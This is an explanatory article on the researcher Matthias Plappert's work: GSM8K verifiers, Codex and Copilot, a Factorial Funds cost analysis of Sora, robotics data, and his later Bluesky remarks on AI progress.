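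The team first hired people to write GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 math problems with solutions in plain English, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. When other workers checked a sample, 1.7% of the problems still led to disagreements about the answer.

In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion weights correctly worked out that five times Brad's share is 100, but then put Brad's share at 25 dollars and gave Jeff all 100. A model that writes one token after another can't go back to fix a mistake, so a single one makes the answer wrong. The team let the models use a calculator for sums the models wrote in a special format, but this doesn't help a model that sets up the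 wrong sum.

With fine-tuning alone, accuracy rose slowly as models grew. Cobbe and colleagues estimated from this trend that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out the steps, but only 5.2% when it had to give the answer at once.

The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. The team trained it as follows:

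1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, on the training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data, because its solutions become too alike with more training.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.
3. The verifier learned to predict these labels. It made a prediction after every token and not just at the end, which worked better.

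For each test problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. On the money problem above, the 175-billion-weight version now gave the correct answer, 80 dollars.

With all the training data, a generator and verifier of 6 billion weights each did slightly better than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion. Cobbe and colleagues described this gain as roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. However, if the computation per token is proportional to the number of weights, writing and checking 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model. With few training problems, the method was no better than fine-tuning.

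The verifier's training labels depend only on the final answer, so it also learns to rate faulty solutions highly when they happen to reach the right number. A large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, which the team took as a sign that verifiers may rely on fairly crude clues. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, because a large enough set is likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

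Models reached 80% much sooner than the trend in size suggested. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with just 1.3 billion weights that scored 68.2% after training on artificial problems with Python solutions, all written by a larger OpenAI model. Adding a verifier raised its score to 81.5%.

### Copilot and the other Codex

Codex became widely known through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, where Plappert later worked, launched Copilot in June 2021. GitHub's research team, GitHub Next, created it with OpenAI, according to Aftandilian's *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)* (2024). Chen and colleagues wrote that Copilot used a separate production version descended from the models in their paper, so the HumanEval scores above do not measure Copilot.

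In the interview *Copilots Everywhere* (Dohmke and Yan, 2024), Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, recalled colleagues trying an early Codex on a video call in 2020. He explained that presenting the model's output as autocomplete was a way around its mistakes. People are used to ignoring a bad suggestion and typing on, so a model that is often wrong can still be useful. He said that soon after the 2021 preview, Copilot was writing about 25% of the code in files where it was enabled. This figure doesn't measure time saved.

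In May 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a different product. *Introducing Codex* (2025) presents an agent that works on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, for up to half an hour in its own copy of a project. Unlike the 2021 model, which only wrote code, the agent can run the tests and revise its work until they pass. Its model, codex-1, was a version of o3 that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. The announcement lists only OpenAI as its author and does not mention Plappert, and his part in the 2021 paper is not evidence that he worked on the agent.

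Tests of coding ability have also changed. HumanEval was still common in 2024, when *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* used it to chart progress. OpenAI tested codex-1 on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix reported faults in real projects. The company stopped using that benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the unit tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

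## After OpenAI: GitHub and public remarks on AI progress

Plappert had left OpenAI by February 2023, when *Europe's OpenAI alumni* (Smith, 2023) listed him as a senior machine learning researcher at GitHub, living in Berlin. The newest entries under his name in dblp are from 2021, but a paper can appear after one of its authors has left, so they don't narrow the date down much. No public source gives the exact date he left, his reasons for leaving or the date he joined GitHub.

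His work at GitHub is just as poorly documented, and no public record connects him with a particular project there. He would have been an obvious person to work on Copilot, which GitHub sells, because he co-authored the Codex paper.

His next known job was in venture capital. Zonebourse, a French financial data site, lists him as a partner from 1 May 2023 at Factorial Funds, a Los Angeles firm founded in 2020. He may have continued doing research, since his GitHub profile still described him in May 2024 as a research scientist interested in robotics, language models and code synthesis. An undated profile on the networking site me.sh describes him as the founder of a German company, dfdx labs GmbH, and a former venture partner at Factorial, a title that often means part-time work. The me.sh profile is weak evidence because it is full of praise and reads as if a machine wrote it. His current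 job is unknown.

### The Factorial report on Sora

The longest text on AI progress connected to Plappert is *Under The Hood*, a Factorial Funds report on Sora, OpenAI's model for generating up to a minute of video from a written description. It dates from early 2024, since CoinDesk (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, called it recent on 3 April. The report has no byline and uses "we" throughout, but it gives Plappert's address at the firm for comments, so he probably wrote at least part of it. The opinions are still the firm's, and he may not have shared all of them.

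OpenAI had disclosed little about Sora, so Factorial worked largely from an earlier paper on DiT, a diffusion model that generates images. DiT starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. To reduce computation, it operates on a compressed version of the image. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, but the compressed version is a 64 by 64 grid with 4,096 positions. Sora appears to compress video in the same way, and also across time.

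DiT uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the quality of its output improved predictably with more computation. OpenAI reported the same for Sora and showed sample videos at one, four and 32 times a base amount of computation. Factorial Funds therefore expected larger models and more training to bring rapid progress, as they had with language models. Samples chosen by OpenAI at only three levels of computation are weak evidence on their own, but text and image models had already shown the same pattern.

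Factorial thought most of Sora's "secret sauce" lay in its training data, which had to pair videos with descriptions. Plappert's team in Karlsruhe had asked volunteers to write descriptions of movements. OpenAI had published a less laborious method for images, in which people describe some of the examples and a model learns from these to describe the rest. Factorial believed OpenAI had used the same method for Sora.

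To estimate the cost of training Sora, Factorial started from the roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations that the largest DiT model needed and multiplied:

10²¹ × 30 × 4 × 90 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

The factor of 30 accounts for a larger network, based on a guess that Sora has 20 billion weights, compared with DiT's 675 million. The factor of 4 accounts for more training data. One minute of video has 1,440 frames, which eightfold compression reduces to 180. Factorial halved this to 90 because it assumed that half of the data was still images. Using a factor of 10 for the data instead of 4 raises the total to 2.7 × 10²⁵. These totals are equivalent to running between 4,200 and 10,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month.

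Factorial warned that these numbers were highly uncertain, and they are probably too low for the model it describes. The chip count assumes that every H100 runs at its full theoretical speed, but elsewhere in the report the firm calls 50% of that speed more realistic. The calculation also treats a video as 180 separate images, but a transformer that compares all the frames with each other needs more than 180 times the computation of one image.

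Sora needs computation to generate each video as well as to train. By Factorial's figures, generating one minute of video takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. If unconfirmed reports of GPT-4's size are right, that is some 800 times as many as GPT-4 would need for 1,000 tokens of text. After 15 to 38 million minutes of video, Sora would have used more computation for generating than for training. For comparison, users were uploading about 43 million minutes of video to YouTube every day.

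The report's best-known estimate is that AI video on TikTok and YouTube would need about 720,000 H100s at peak times. CoinDesk repeated it and observed that this was more than the big technology companies had owned in 2023. The estimate is too low because of an arithmetic error. Factorial assumed that AI would make half of TikTok's 17 million daily minutes and 15% of YouTube's 43 million, which it correctly worked out as 8.5 and 6.5 million. These add up to 15 million, but the report gives 10.7 million, which is what halving the TikTok figure twice would give. At 120 minutes per chip per day, and with the report's eightfold allowance for idle capacity, busy hours and discarded attempts, the correct answer is about a million chips.

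An error of this size matters less than the assumptions about how much video AI would generate, which were guesses. Factorial also mentioned research on generating videos in fewer steps, which could greatly reduce the computing required.

### Data for robots

In 2019, Plappert was optimistic about simulation. Once researchers know how to train a model there, he said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube*, "you can have effectively endless data". He considered the method very general and perhaps useful beyond handling objects. But in a BBC report reposted by Courteville Group, where he is described as "team leader for robotics at OpenAI", he said solving the cube with a real robot hand was "actually extremely difficult".

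By 2024 Factorial Funds was less satisfied with simulation. The firm argued that simulated data is often unrealistic and that real data is expensive to collect, especially for rare events. It added that "there is no internet full of robots doing tasks". Factorial hoped that video models would help. Sora could change the setting of a clip of a red car from a forest road to a jungle, and a developer might use the same technique to turn day into night or change the weather. OpenAI's robotics team had similarly varied the colours and lighting in its simulated images by hand.

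A more ambitious idea was to train robots inside the video model. To predict video well, a model has to learn something about how objects move, so it might serve as a simulator that nobody had to program. Factorial pointed to Genie, a Google DeepMind model that had learned to simulate video games from recordings without being told which buttons the players pressed. But Factorial also cautioned that planning with such a model might be inefficient, because a model trained to produce pixels must keep track of every leaf moving in the wind, even if the robot only needs to pick up a cup.

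Bill Peebles, who co-wrote the DiT paper and later helped lead Sora at OpenAI, remained confident in this approach. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, he argued that video holds less intelligence per bit than text, but that there is so much more of it that developers won't run out soon. In Vanderbilt University's *Dean Matthew Johnson-Roberson on the Automated Podcast* (2026), Johnson-Roberson, a robotics researcher and dean at Vanderbilt, says that besides data, robotics lacks a simple learning objective like the one that let language models grow so quickly. Predicting video is a candidate, but it may be a poor one because, as the moving leaves show, a model can get better at it without getting better at anything a robot needs.

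### Posts on Bluesky

Plappert's other known remarks are short posts on Bluesky between November 2024 and February 2025. In December 2024 he wrote that he had deleted or deactivated his X account, so the record of his earlier remarks is incomplete. The gap covers his time at GitHub and most of his time at OpenAI.

In November 2024, Plappert rejected the description of language models as "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had introduced the phrase in 2021 for systems that string words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Bender recounts in *Stochastic Parrots* (2026) that she has followed its use on social media ever since.

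Plappert's own field offers a good argument for his view. Codex solved HumanEval problems that it could not simply have copied from GitHub, and its programs had to work, not just look plausible, to pass the tests. Plappert therefore has a strong case if "parrot" means a system that only repeats what it has seen. But Bender's claim was about meaning, and passing tests doesn't prove that a model understands what its program is for. Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, has since narrowed the claim to language models, excluding the larger AI systems built around them. She also defends the phrase as a guard against treating AI as human. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts that this danger is real but disputes that the phrase was originally meant to address it.

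In December 2024, Plappert remarked that AI could solve olympiad problems but couldn't run his errands. Olympiad problems suit reinforcement learning because they are self-contained and a computer can often check the answers. Errands involve other people, private accounts and mistakes that may be hard to undo. Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before moving to the coding company Cursor, made a related point a year later in Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). He discussed why a gold-medal result at the programming olympiad hadn't changed the world, and argued that reinforcement learning does not generalise beyond the kinds of tasks used in training.

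By then, however, AI was starting to run errands. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that appeared in late 2025, connects to a user's email, calendar and other tools. It can book flights, sort messages and schedule meetings, according to Briefly's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*, and it collected more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, soon joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, which chief executive Sam Altman expected to become a core part of the company's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. Stars measure interest, not reliability, and an assistant saves little time if the user has to check every booking. Still, Plappert's remark is out of date for errands that a person could do on a computer, though it holds up better for physical ones.

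In January 2025 Plappert praised the papers of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, depend on outside investors. DeepSeek got its money from a hedge fund run by its founder.

OpenAI's history supports him. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July 2019 (The Robot Report), and *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) describes how the billionaire Vinod Khosla invested after Altman lost the support he was counting on from Elon Musk. But dependence on investors is not necessarily a weakness. Lazarus ranks Khosla's investment among the most lucrative AI bets in venture capital, and returns like that make it easier to raise more money. Plappert's point would matter most if investors lost interest before customers were paying enough to cover the cost of new models.

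In February 2025 Plappert doubted that humanoid robots would soon be working in people's homes. He had reason to be cautious, because OpenAI's robot hand was meant as a step toward general-purpose household assistants, according to The Robot Report. Shariq Hashme, another former OpenAI employee, was more hopeful in Smith's 2023 article. He was building a home robot to cook and do laundry and expected to have something to share within the year.

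In May 2026, more than a year after Plappert's post, Vanderbilt University reported that Johnson-Roberson still saw robotics as stuck between promise and deployment. The best evidence against that view is OpenAI's reason for closing its second robotics team, which was that general-purpose models can now control robots. If so, robotics may advance faster as those models improve, and doubts based on the slow work of 2019 would carry less weight. But a home robot must also be safe around children, affordable and able to work in every house's different kitchen, and better models solve only part of that. "Soon" doesn't specify a date, but Plappert's caution was reasonable for at least the first year.

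He was also optimistic that month about Europe's ability to absorb automation. Where household robots are concerned, this remains untested.

Plappert has no known public position on alignment, AI regulation, catastrophic risk or when AI might match people at most tasks. The Factorial report is about usefulness, data and computing power. The Codex paper discusses misalignment, but nothing shows that Plappert wrote that part, so it isn't evidence of his personal views.
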